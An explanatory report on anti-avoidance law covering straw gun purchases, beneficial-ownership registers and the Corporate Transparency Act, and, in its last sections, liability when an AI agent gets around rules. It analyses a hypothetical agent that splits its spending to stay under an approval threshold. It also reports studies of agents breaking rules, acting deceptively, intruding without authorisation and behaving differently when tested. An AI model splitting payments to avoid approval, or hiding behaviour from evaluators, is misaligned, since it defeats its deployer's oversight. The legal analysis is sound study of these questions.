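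By June 2024 the Justice Department had charged 525 defendants in 280 cases under the new provisions. Congress also told the U.S. Sentencing Commission to increase the penalties in its guidelines. Congress wanted even straw purchasers without significant criminal histories to receive sentences that would deter others, but asked the commission to take account of coercion and domestic violence.

### Constitutional challenges in 2025 and 2026

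Defendants and gun owners have meanwhile challenged the older rules that the check depends on. Since 2022 the government has had to show that a restriction on conduct covered by the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

The most important recent ruling for dealers is the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Deare* (2026), issued on 19 November. A jury had convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence and of making false statements in dealers' records. The trial judge had refused to dismiss the charges, mainly because he or she reasoned that licensing and record-keeping rules do not affect anyone's right to have a gun. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the Second Amendment covers gun sales, and sent the case back without holding the rules invalid. If courts later strike down the rules, the false-statement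 offences would lose much of their basis, since they protect the checks and records required of dealers.

Two months earlier, Judge Jerry Smith (2026), in *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, had struck down the federal ban on selling handguns directly to residents of other states. In *Abramski*, Scalia had accepted that this ban would make the lie material if the uncle, Alvarez, counted as the buyer, because he lived in another state. Kagan relied on the requirements that a buyer show identification, appear in person and undergo a background check, so her reasoning does not depend on the ban.

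In August 2025, the Second Circuit, in New York, had taken a different view of a related rule. According to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Confirms That Certain Prohibitions on Transporting or Receiving Firearms Purchased*, the court upheld a ban on bringing home guns bought in another state. The defendant, a New York resident, had obtained his guns through a straw purchaser in South Carolina.

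### How common straw purchasing is

The best figures come from a survey of ATF agents about 9,708 trafficking investigations they opened from 2017 to 2021 and closed by March 2023. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* reports that straw purchasers were involved in 3,305 (39.5%) of the 8,373 cases in which agents knew how the guns had reached the illegal market. Unlicensed dealing was slightly more common, at 40.7%, and some cases involved both. The share involving straw purchasers rose from 38.1% in 2017 to 42.6% in 2021, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*.

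Most of these operations were small. Cases with straw purchasers involved an average of 11 guns, compared with 57 in cases with a corrupt licensed dealer. But where agents had the information, they linked trafficked guns to a shooting in 24% of straw-purchase cases, compared with 15% of all trafficking cases.

These are shares of investigations, not of all the guns that criminals obtain. A new gun from a licensed dealer leaves a paper trail, which probably makes straw purchases easier to detect than informal sales. ATF also generally leaves thefts from private owners to local police.

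Most prosecutions succeeded. ATF referred suspects to prosecutors in 35% of its investigations. Of 5,820 people referred, 74% were indicted, and courts convicted 92% of those, or about two-thirds of those referred. The figures cover every kind of trafficking and mostly reflect the law before section 932. For those sent to prison, the most common sentence was two years or less.

### Whether enforcement reduces the supply

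High conviction rates do not show that criminals found it harder to get guns, because a trafficker who loses one straw purchaser may recruit another. Many candidates can pass a background check. Among traffickers whose backgrounds were known to agents, 37% had no known criminal activity.

The evidence about dealers is somewhat better. Corrupt dealers were involved in almost 9% of the trafficking cases in an ATF report from 2000, but in less than 2% of the cases from 2017 to 2021 in a later report. ATF suggests that stricter screening, better regulation, successful prosecutions and improved business practices may all have contributed. If so, the effect could be large, because one corrupt dealer can supply as many guns as several straw purchasers. But the two reports used different methods, and a smaller share of cases does not necessarily mean fewer guns.

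The share of cases with straw purchasers fell much less over the same period, from almost half in the years the earlier report covered. This is possibly because a dealer has a business to protect and regular contact with ATF, while a straw purchaser may buy only once or twice and never expect to meet an ATF agent.

A stronger test would compare the guns that police recover in the affected cities with those recovered in similar cities where enforcement had not changed. If prosecutions reduce supply, police in the affected cities should find fewer guns that a dealer had sold within the past year or so. Researchers would also need to check whether criminals had switched to stolen or home-made guns.

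### The conditions for a ban on straw purchases

The declaration works only if the buyer has to go through a gatekeeper who must ask for it. Dealers fill that role for new guns, but a buyer can avoid them by finding a private seller or making a gun at home. Lawmakers partly address homemade guns by defining firearms to include kits and conversion devices. The gatekeeper also has to pay attention. In a case described by the legal blog circuit9, a shop employee became suspicious of how a woman was choosing guns and called ATF. An agent then found messages on her phone between her and her son, who was prohibited from having guns, about the purchase.

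The ban also depends on an intermediary whom the authorities can punish. A straw purchaser has to show identification and sign the form, so investigators can start with that person. People who can pass a background check also tend to have more to lose from a conviction than felons do. The threat of punishment is weaker against someone under pressure from a violent partner. Such pressure may not be rare, since 72% of the women whom agents identified as traffickers were straw purchasers.

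Finally, investigators need to establish who the real buyer was, but agents identified at least one end user in only 45% of their cases. Prosecutors can sometimes prove the false-statement offence without knowing exactly who the buyer was, because a straw purchaser who bought rifles for "El Mano" lied on the form whoever El Mano was. But under section 932, they must show what the straw purchaser had reason to believe about the other person's record or plans.

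## Disclosure of the people behind nominee owners

A straw purchaser's role usually ends when the gun changes hands, but a nominee can hold a company on another person's behalf for decades. Many governments therefore make companies report who really owns or controls them.

### Legal owners, nominees and beneficial owners

Suppose Anna wants to own a company, Larch Ltd, without appearing in its records. She pays Ben, who works for a firm that sets up companies, to hold all 100 shares in his name. Ben agrees to vote as Anna tells him and to pass any dividends on to her. He is the *legal owner*, because the company's list of shareholders names him. He is also a *nominee*, a person or company that holds an asset or office in its own name on another's instructions. Anna is the *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. If Ben had bought the shares for himself,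 he would be both the legal and the beneficial owner, and would not be a nominee.

Anna could hide further by having a foreign company hold the shares and a nominee director sign Larch's contracts. None of this is necessarily illegal. Stockbrokers routinely hold clients' shares through nominee companies because it makes trading easier.

A disclosure rule only requires somebody to report Anna's name, and does not forbid her arrangement or cancel its effects. Her name is reported so that the authorities can apply other rules to her. Without disclosure, for example, a bank cannot add up one person's cash transactions if that person uses three nominees who appear to be unrelated customers.

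### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and assesses more than 200 jurisdictions. Since a revision in March 2022, its Recommendation 24 has required countries to make companies find out who their beneficial owners are. A public body must also hold this information, unless the country has another system that gives the authorities equally efficient access.

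Countries generally use two tests to identify a beneficial owner. One is holding a set percentage of the shares or votes, which the FATF standard caps at 25%. The other is actual control, for instance through a right to appoint the directors. Countries need the second test because people can easily avoid the first. If Anna divides Larch's shares equally among five relatives, each holds only 20%, but she still controls the company if all five vote as she tells them.

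The standard also deals with nominees directly. Countries can choose one or more of these measures:

- make nominees disclose that they are nominees, and for whom they act, to the company and the register;
- license nominees and keep a record of the people they act for;
- ban nominee shareholders and directors altogether.

Holding shares for somebody else never makes a nominee the beneficial owner. A company that reports Ben as Larch's beneficial owner has therefore filed a false report, even though he appears in its list of shareholders.

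### The UK register and the EU rules

The UK has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. A company must name anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person behind the nominee.

For years Companies House, which keeps the register, did little to check what companies filed. To expose this, the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company in 2013 in the name of Vince Cable, the minister responsible for company law, without Cable's knowledge. He later did the same with other politicians. In 2018 a court convicted Brewer and ordered him to pay more than £12,000. The government described the case as the first successful prosecution of its kind.

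Parliament gave Companies House the power to question and reject filings, starting in March 2024. In November 2025 compulsory identity checks began for new directors, with a year-long phase-in for existing directors and people with significant control. The checks typically compare a person's face with their passport or other photo identification. They would stop someone from registering a company in Cable's name, but they would not expose Ben, who would pass using his own identity. To discover that he takes instructions from Anna, an official would need to see their agreement, trace the dividends or hear from an informant.

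The European Union also moved towards public registers, but its Court of Justice limited them in November 2022. In *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, it struck down a rule that gave any member of the public access to beneficial owners' details. The court accepted that transparency can help prevent money laundering. But it held that unlimited access went further than necessary and seriously interfered with owners' privacy, since anyone could study a person's investments and keep a copy of the data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries then closed their registers to the public.

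Under the EU's 2024 legislation, authorities have direct access to registers of beneficial owners, while other people must show a legitimate interest. Journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering can qualify. Registrars must check the information they receive. From 10 July 2027, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will set the ownership test at 25% *or more*, and nominees will have to tell the company whom they act for.

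The regulation also covers how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. If Anna owns 50% of a company that owns 50% of Larch, she indirectly owns 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of Larch and meets the EU test. If she also owns 10% of Larch directly, her total is 35%. The separate test of control still applies to people whose percentage is too low.

Public access lets outsiders find mistakes, which is useful where officials do little checking. The EU has limited public access somewhat to protect privacy, so it depends more on its registrars to find mistakes.

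### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, cites Congress's finding that people form more than two million companies a year in the United States, mostly under state laws that do not require them to disclose the beneficial owners. Congress responded by passing the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill passed over President Trump's veto.

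Reporting began on 1 January 2024. Companies had to give FinCEN the name of anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. About 32 million companies were covered, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN's 2023 rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards*, allowed only authorised recipients to see the reports.

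Two federal judges in Texas blocked the reporting rules nationwide, and the last of their orders lapsed on 18 February 2025. Twelve days later the Treasury, under a new administration, said it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or companies. On 26 March FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. The rule also stopped requiring foreign companies to report owners who were "US persons", such as American citizens. By then FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from US companies.

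FinCEN made these exemptions permanent in a final rule announced on 11 August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), it will also delete what US persons have already reported. It plans a single deletion, which will not cover filings made after 10 February 2027. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only their foreign owners. Bisanz and colleagues estimated that the interim rule left about 20,000 such companies. Aschettino's later estimate, in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, is about 28,000. Either figure is less than 0.1% of the companies originally covered.

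### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

The Treasury Secretary may exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) relied heavily on cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion in labour on their first reports, or roughly $680 each. Most of these companies were small businesses with no connection to crime. Business groups made the same case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Treasury Applauding Interim Final Rule on Corporate Transparency Act* (2025).

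The government also argued that foreign companies posed greater risks, and that banks would still ask business customers who owned them. It later defended the deletion by citing privacy and information security. Those concerns are reasonable, since the database holds personal details of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

The government's evidence on usefulness was much weaker. FinCEN admitted that it had not done the quantitative analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its existing estimates were partly speculative. In 2022 the Treasury had described the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. The bank checks are only a partial substitute. A company that never opens a US bank account avoids them, and FinCEN relaxed them in February 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*,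 a bank may now identify a customer's owners when it opens the first account and check again only if it has reason to doubt the answer or its own risk procedures require it.

The exemption also gives foreign owners an easy way to avoid reporting. A foreigner who registers a foreign company in Delaware must report, but one who forms a new Delaware company need not. *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, in Business Law Today, points out that an existing foreign company can move its American operations into a US subsidiary. CREW (2025), a government-ethics watchdog, argued that without ownership reports the authorities cannot know whether a US company is a shell for foreign interests. This is the critics' best argument, because it starts from the government's own view that foreign owners are the main danger.

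Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) gives the example of the Zheng organisation, which used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and redistribute fentanyl. The case shows that traffickers use American companies, but an ownership report might not have exposed these traffickers, because they could have named a nominee and FinCEN had no system for checking the answer. The FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026) nevertheless lists associations of prosecutors and narcotics officers among the supporters of the Act that created the register.

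On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that FinCEN exempted 99.9% of businesses and announced the deletion of reports without public comment. An important question is how far the Treasury's power to exempt a "class of entities" extends. Read literally, it could cover all US companies, but that would mean Congress wrote a law about American shell companies and let the Treasury remove nearly all of its content. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, US companies remain exempt while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting reports.

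FATF published its own assessment on 1 December 2026, based on a visit in March. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF rated US measures on ownership transparency "Low", as it had in 2016, although it praised much of the wider system. FATF found that US authorities can identify beneficial owners in complex investigations, but that scattered records and slow access keep them from doing so systematically. It asked the United States to make ownership information on US companies available to federal authorities and to end the exemption for US persons. The United States has three years to act.

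### Asking for anonymous companies by email

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran the best-known field experiments on how easily people can hide behind a company. For *Global Shell Games*, first published as a report in 2012, they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies. Each email asked for a new company and stressed confidentiality. Under international standards, the firms should have asked for certified identity documents. In 48% of replies they did not, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all.

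The researchers varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behaviour. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway. Other versions mentioned the international rules, offered extra money for secrecy or hinted at corruption or terrorism. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to ask for proper documents, even when the email referred to penalties. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask.

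Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A plausible explanation is that tax havens had come under foreign pressure to license and inspect these firms, while most American states did neither. If so, supervision matters more than a written rule. The experiment did not test this directly, because a sentence in a stranger's email is a poor substitute for an inspection.

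The researchers measured firms' replies, not completed sales. Some firms that did not mention documents might have asked for them later, and some that never replied may have been refusing. The emails also predate the UK register and the Corporate Transparency Act. The replies show that many intermediaries would have let a client stay anonymous, but not how well a government register works.

### Property owned through companies

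Property records allow a more direct test of disclosure rules. In 2016 FinCEN began requiring title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The first orders covered homes above $3 million in Manhattan and above $1 million in Miami-Dade County. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018), found that companies' all-cash purchases fell by about 70% after the policy began. The drop suggests that most such buyers had wanted anonymity.

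In a 2022 study of the same policy, which FinCEN had by then extended to many more counties, Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found no clear effect on purchases by companies. They suggested that buyers had little to fear because the authorities did not actively verify the reports. Because the two studies' results differ so much, the American orders are weak evidence that disclosure deters anyone.

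Since August 2022, overseas companies that own land in the UK have had to name their beneficial owners on a separate register. Collin and his co-authors also studied this reform and found that companies based in tax havens bought less UK property after it. However, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani and colleagues matched the register with land records and found that for 71% of properties owned by overseas companies, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public. Trusts were one important reason. The authorities could see some of the information closed to the public, so they knew more than this figure suggests.

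Disclosure rules can also push money into assets they leave out. Under the Common Reporting Standard, over 100 countries exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts and other financial assets, but the original standard did not cover real estate. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry found that people exposed to the standard bought more UK property through offshore companies after it took effect. They estimated that 24% to 27% of the money that left tax havens in response went into property. A researcher who looked only at bank accounts would have wrongly counted this money as evidence that disclosure worked.

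### The conditions for disclosure

A disclosure rule needs a human at the end of the chain of ownership. In Larch's case this is Anna, however many companies she puts in between. But some companies have hundreds of small shareholders, none of whom has control, and some trusts exist for a purpose rather than for particular people. The usual fallback is to record a senior manager. That gives the authorities someone to contact, but the manager may not benefit from the company or decide what it does.

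Somebody must also verify the report, and checking a passport is not enough, because a nominee like Ben can show a genuine one. A registrar can compare filings with tax and bank records, or look for one person who supposedly controls hundreds of unrelated businesses. Banks, journalists and business partners can report discrepancies if they have access to the filings. None of these methods will reliably uncover a private agreement between two people who trust each other, but a nominee who works for many clients is easier to find.

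Penalties for false filing have to fall on someone who knows the truth. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a person who wilfully files false information can face up to two years in prison, and the UK has a similar maximum for knowingly false filings. That threat may persuade Ben to refuse the job or name Anna, but it will do much less if he lives abroad, has no assets and lent his name for $50. The authorities also have to prosecute people who hide owners, not only people like Brewer who announce what they have done.

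A register must last, because investigators may need to know who owned a company years ago. A federal appeals court upheld the American Act against its main constitutional challenge in December 2025, and MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the justices refused to hear two challenges on the first day of their 2026 term. By then the Treasury had used a power in the Act itself to exempt almost every company. A legislature that wants a register to outlast a change of government could limit the power to exempt companies and require officials to keep old reports for a fixed period. If FinCEN completes the deletion, a future administration that wants the information back will have to ask millions of companies to file again.

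## Whose purpose counts when an AI agent finds the way around

Many anti-avoidance rules depend on what a person knew or wanted. For example, a bank customer who splits a cash transaction into smaller ones is guilty only if they meant to keep the bank from reporting it. Such rules are hard to apply when an AI agent finds a way around a ban and nobody asked it to.

Suppose Maya runs a translation website and gives an AI agent one instruction, to keep the site online. The agent pays for its servers and model calls from a wallet that holds customers' payments. Under the sample ban, it can spend up to $500 a week without approval from a named person, here Maya. One week its costs rise to $900, so it opens a second wallet and pays $450 from each. Maya did not suggest this and does not know about it. Suppose also that the legislature, copying the American law on cash, has made it an offence to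 split an agent's spending for the purpose of avoiding approval.

It is unclear who has committed that offence, for these reasons:

1. The law punishes a substitute route only if someone chose it in order to avoid a rule.
2. An agent may choose such a route without its deployer knowing.
3. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it.
4. There may therefore be nobody to punish who had the required state of mind.

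Only some anti-avoidance rules depend on a person's purpose. An aggregation rule, for example, which adds a customer's transactions together, applies whatever the customer intended. Purpose therefore matters most for criminal offences that separate people who meant to avoid a rule from people who did the same thing innocently.

### Whether agents find substitute routes unprompted

The second premise holds only if an agent can find a gap in a rule and will use it without being told to. The evidence on ability comes mostly from tax. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that searches for tax plans. They modelled an American technology company that owns a patent and earns fixed revenues in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The company could also use Bermuda as a tax haven. Its only possible moves were to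 create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it.

The researchers wrote the relevant company and tax laws as formal rules, and the program tried many sequences of moves. Every plan that earned revenue in all four countries was economically equivalent, so after-tax profits should have been about the same, but some plans were much more profitable. The best ones relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. A second program looked for a common structure and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This was the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

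The prototype rediscovered a famous loophole from a small set of laws that the researchers had selected. A general loophole-finder would first have to turn legal text into formal rules, and even the larger language models could not do this reliably.

Language models can also work directly from the legal text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gave two models the laws, background facts and goals behind 36 known American tax schemes and asked for a plan for each. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully worked.

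One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. The taxpayer starts with the largest share of an investment fund. The fund makes two opposite bets, so one gains whatever the other loses. It sells the losing bet and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, and when the fund sells the winning bet later that year, most of the gain goes to them. Both models date from 2024, so their low success rates are weak evidence of what agents can find in late 2026.

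*Legal Zero-Days* (2025) extends the concern to AI law, with a scenario in which an AI system finds flaws that invalidate key provisions of safety legislation. Finding flaws in a short ban with a numerical threshold would be much easier than finding them in the US tax code.

In both tax experiments, though, the researchers had asked for a plan. Other work provides evidence that agents break or bend rules without such a request. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in situations where a regulation conflicted with what the user wanted. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and the example of peers each led to large failures to comply. Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the best and worst models differed by 46 percentage points.

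METR, which evaluates AI models, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents in real use routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks. In August, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

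None of this work tested whether an agent would split its own spending to avoid an approval rule. But splitting the spending would take much less ingenuity than the tax schemes, and it would help the agent finish its task. The second premise is therefore plausible, at least where the deployer does not watch the agent's payments.

### An agent's legal status and state of mind

The third premise is correct, but making agents legal persons would not solve the problem. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that role.

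The law can also give an agent duties without making it a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Spanish investment funds are a partial precedent. As Hernandez Delgado (2025) points out in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, they are not legal persons, but courts and regulators can fine them in their own name and take the money from a separate pool of assets. She suggests that an agent could have a similar pool. This fits awkwardly with a ban on self-funding, because a fine on the agent would have an effect only if the agent had money.

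Scholars also disagree about whether an agent can have a purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may consist largely of a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which a program could have without feelings. They add that judges need not settle the philosophical question. A court could treat an agent as knowing any information it received during the task, and could infer its purpose from its instructions, its behaviour and the reasoning many models write out as they work. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

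The agent's written reasoning could be very good evidence. If the agent wrote in its log that each wallet should stay below $500 so that Maya does not have to approve anything, a court would know more about the split than the IRS knew about most of the deposits it seized. METR found that the most advanced models rely on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, so an incriminating sentence in a log is much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

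Even a log that accurately records why the agent acted is evidence only of the agent's purpose. Maya still had no purpose of avoiding approval, so nobody is liable unless the law treats the agent's purpose as hers or makes somebody liable without proof of such a purpose.

### Who would be liable for the split

Legislators could respond in at least five ways. The table applies them to Maya's case and to two variations. In one, the agent opens the second wallet only as a backup. In the other, Maya suspects that the agent is splitting payments and switches off its spending alerts so that she will not find out.

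| Approach | Agent wanted to avoid approval; Maya suspected nothing | Agent wanted a backup; Maya suspected nothing | Agent wanted to avoid approval; Maya switched off the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge purpose from outward facts | Maya, if the facts suggest no other reason | Nobody, if the facts support the backup explanation | Maya, if the facts suggest no other reason |
| Attribute the agent's conduct and purpose to the deployer | Maya | Nobody | Maya |
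| Treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge | Nobody | Nobody | Maya, if the offence requires only knowledge |
| Strict liability for any split | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Require developers to take care that agents obey the law | The developer, if it took too little care | Nobody | The developer, if it took too little care |

### Judging purpose from outward facts

A test like the UK tax rule's can work even if a program designed the arrangement, because nobody has to identify the person who had the purpose. The relevant facts here would be that the agent opened the second wallet when its costs passed $500, kept both payments just below the limit and had no other use for the wallet.

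Ayres and Balkin would go further and presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. But avoiding approval is a foreseeable consequence of any split that brings payments below the threshold, including one the agent makes for backup. Unless Maya could rebut the presumption, it would turn an offence based on purpose into one of strict liability.

Ayres and Balkin defend objective standards by asking why the law ever considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person who made online threats understood that they would frighten people, because fear of prosecution might otherwise deter lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no such liberty to protect.

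That is convincing for the program, but the penalty would fall on Maya, who might then stop using agents for lawful work. Patterns of payments can also mislead, as the seizures of lawful cash showed. This approach therefore suits a mild remedy, such as making Maya seek approval for the full $900, better than a criminal conviction.

### Attributing the agent's conduct to the deployer

Under agency law, a person (the *principal*) who acts through someone else (the *agent*) is often bound by what the agent does. Ayres and Balkin would apply this to software, so that nobody could reduce their legal duties by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If Maya had hired a bookkeeper who split the payments to keep the site running, she could not escape a civil claim just because the split was the bookkeeper's idea.

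Courts already do something similar in commercial disputes. Air Canada, for example, was held liable when its customer-service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer. Desai and Riedl (2026) mention the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* but oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. In their view, the law manages human agents through incentives and penalties, while programmers can limit what software can do. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, partly through the interfaces that connect an agent to other services. A wallet provider's interface could, for instance, refuse to open a second wallet until Maya confirms the request. This might well have prevented the split, but it does not settle who is liable if the safeguard is missing or fails.

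Replacing a human with software also removes a deterrent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that human agents have no duty to obey unlawful orders and remain personally liable for unlawful acts. A bookkeeper who fears prosecution might therefore refuse to split payments. An AI agent has no such fear, so the threat of punishment can work only by deterring the deployer.

Attribution is harder to justify in criminal law. Courts do attribute intentions to companies, though some scholars criticise this. If Maya ran the website through a company, a court might attribute the agent's purpose to the company. Convicting Maya personally of intending something she had never thought of would be a much bigger step. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with a founder who sets several agents to work on a start-up and then leaves them unsupervised.

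### Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge

American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would cover Maya if she switched off the alerts because she expected bad news, but not if she never thought about the agent's wallets.

A stricter rule would treat the deployer as knowing whatever the agent's logs contain. The US rules on cash reporting already treat casinos as knowing what is in their own books and logs, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a similar rule about companies and their records. A rule like this for agents would give deployers a good reason to read the logs or pay for software that does. But an agent may produce thousands of pages of logs a week, and treating a deployer as knowing every line comes close to strict liability.

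Knowledge is also different from purpose. Maya might know about the second wallet without caring whether it avoids the approval rule. The defendant in *Ratzlaf*, by contrast, admitted splitting his cash to avoid the reports. To punish a deployer who knew but did nothing, the legislature would need a different offence, such as knowingly allowing an agent to split its spending.

### Strict liability and reasonable care

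Strict liability removes the need to prove anyone's state of mind. One possible duty that O'Keefe and colleagues list would make any deployer strictly liable if their agent does not follow the law. In Maya's case, the legislature could go further and punish every split that brings payments below the threshold. But this would punish a careful deployer as severely as a reckless one and treat a harmless backup wallet as an offence.

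Strict liability leaves other obstacles in place. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that liability after the event is enough where the stakes are high, because unlawful behaviour by agents may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and companies can arrange to have too little money to pay. Strict liability also does not help if nobody can find the deployer.

Ayres and Balkin prefer a middle course for most cases. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI program had acted reasonably. A court might ask whether Maya had set a total spending limit, kept the alerts on and told the agent about the approval rule. If she had, and the agent still split its spending, she would probably not be liable, but the developer might be if the agent's design was defective.

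This seems fairer than strict liability, but it is unclear what a reasonable deployer could check. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how well a model would comply. A deployer who used that information to choose carefully could still end up with a model that breaks rules.

### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the violation by having AI agents in high-stakes settings refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the person giving the orders. The legal duty could fall on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses the agent. They are most confident about requiring tests before a government deploys agents, and less sure what to require of private companies.

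This approach avoids some disputes about mental states. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property complies with a law against fraud, whether or not it can intend to deceive. The approach works less well for splitting payments. Two payments of $450 are innocent unless the purpose was to avoid approval, so the agent would have to examine its own reasons or avoid every split that might look suspicious.

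It is also uncertain whether developers can build such agents reliably. Okamoto and colleagues found that putting a rule in an agent's standing instructions was not enough alone. Hernandez Delgado cites research on models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and she worries that agents might obey the law only while someone is evaluating them. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes checking every step an agent takes, because an agent can break a rule along the way and still produce a result that looks compliant. For instance, a test that checked only whether Maya's website stayed online would miss the second wallet.

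Hernandez Delgado's other objection is more specific to avoidance. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the closest strategy that the wording permits. If the legislature had passed only the sample ban, without an offence of splitting, such an agent might conclude that two wallets at $450 were lawful. To follow the spirit of the law, it would have to work out what the ban is for, which requires some of the contested value judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest designing agents to accept the law as a standard for their conduct instead of just trying to avoid sanctions. That might discourage an agent from looking for gaps, but the agent would still need a way to interpret ambiguous rules.

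O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would decide. This would be difficult in a case like *Liberty Global*, where the judges disagreed about whether to look at the whole plan or at each step. An approval rule is easier, because an agent that is unsure whether it may open a second wallet can ask Maya.

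## Anti-circumvention clauses in AI laws and bills

Legislators have begun to write anti-avoidance rules into AI laws and bills, mostly with companies in mind. A developer might split itself into subsidiaries, serve European customers from abroad, or leave a shell company with no assets to pay the damages. Very few of these provisions cover an agent that, like Maya's, finds its own way around a rule.

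### Counting affiliates and later training

California's SB 53 adds amounts together before comparing them with a threshold, much as American banking rules do with cash. It was enacted on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish basic facts about each new frontier model. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

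*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, classes a developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a group builds its models in a company with $50 million in revenue and sells access through a sister company with $600 million. Their combined revenue is $650 million, so the first company counts as large, whatever the group's reason for separating the two.

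The Act's definitions leave "control" undefined, so California could face a dispute like *Deans Knight* over whether an investor with few votes but a veto over nearly every decision is an affiliate.

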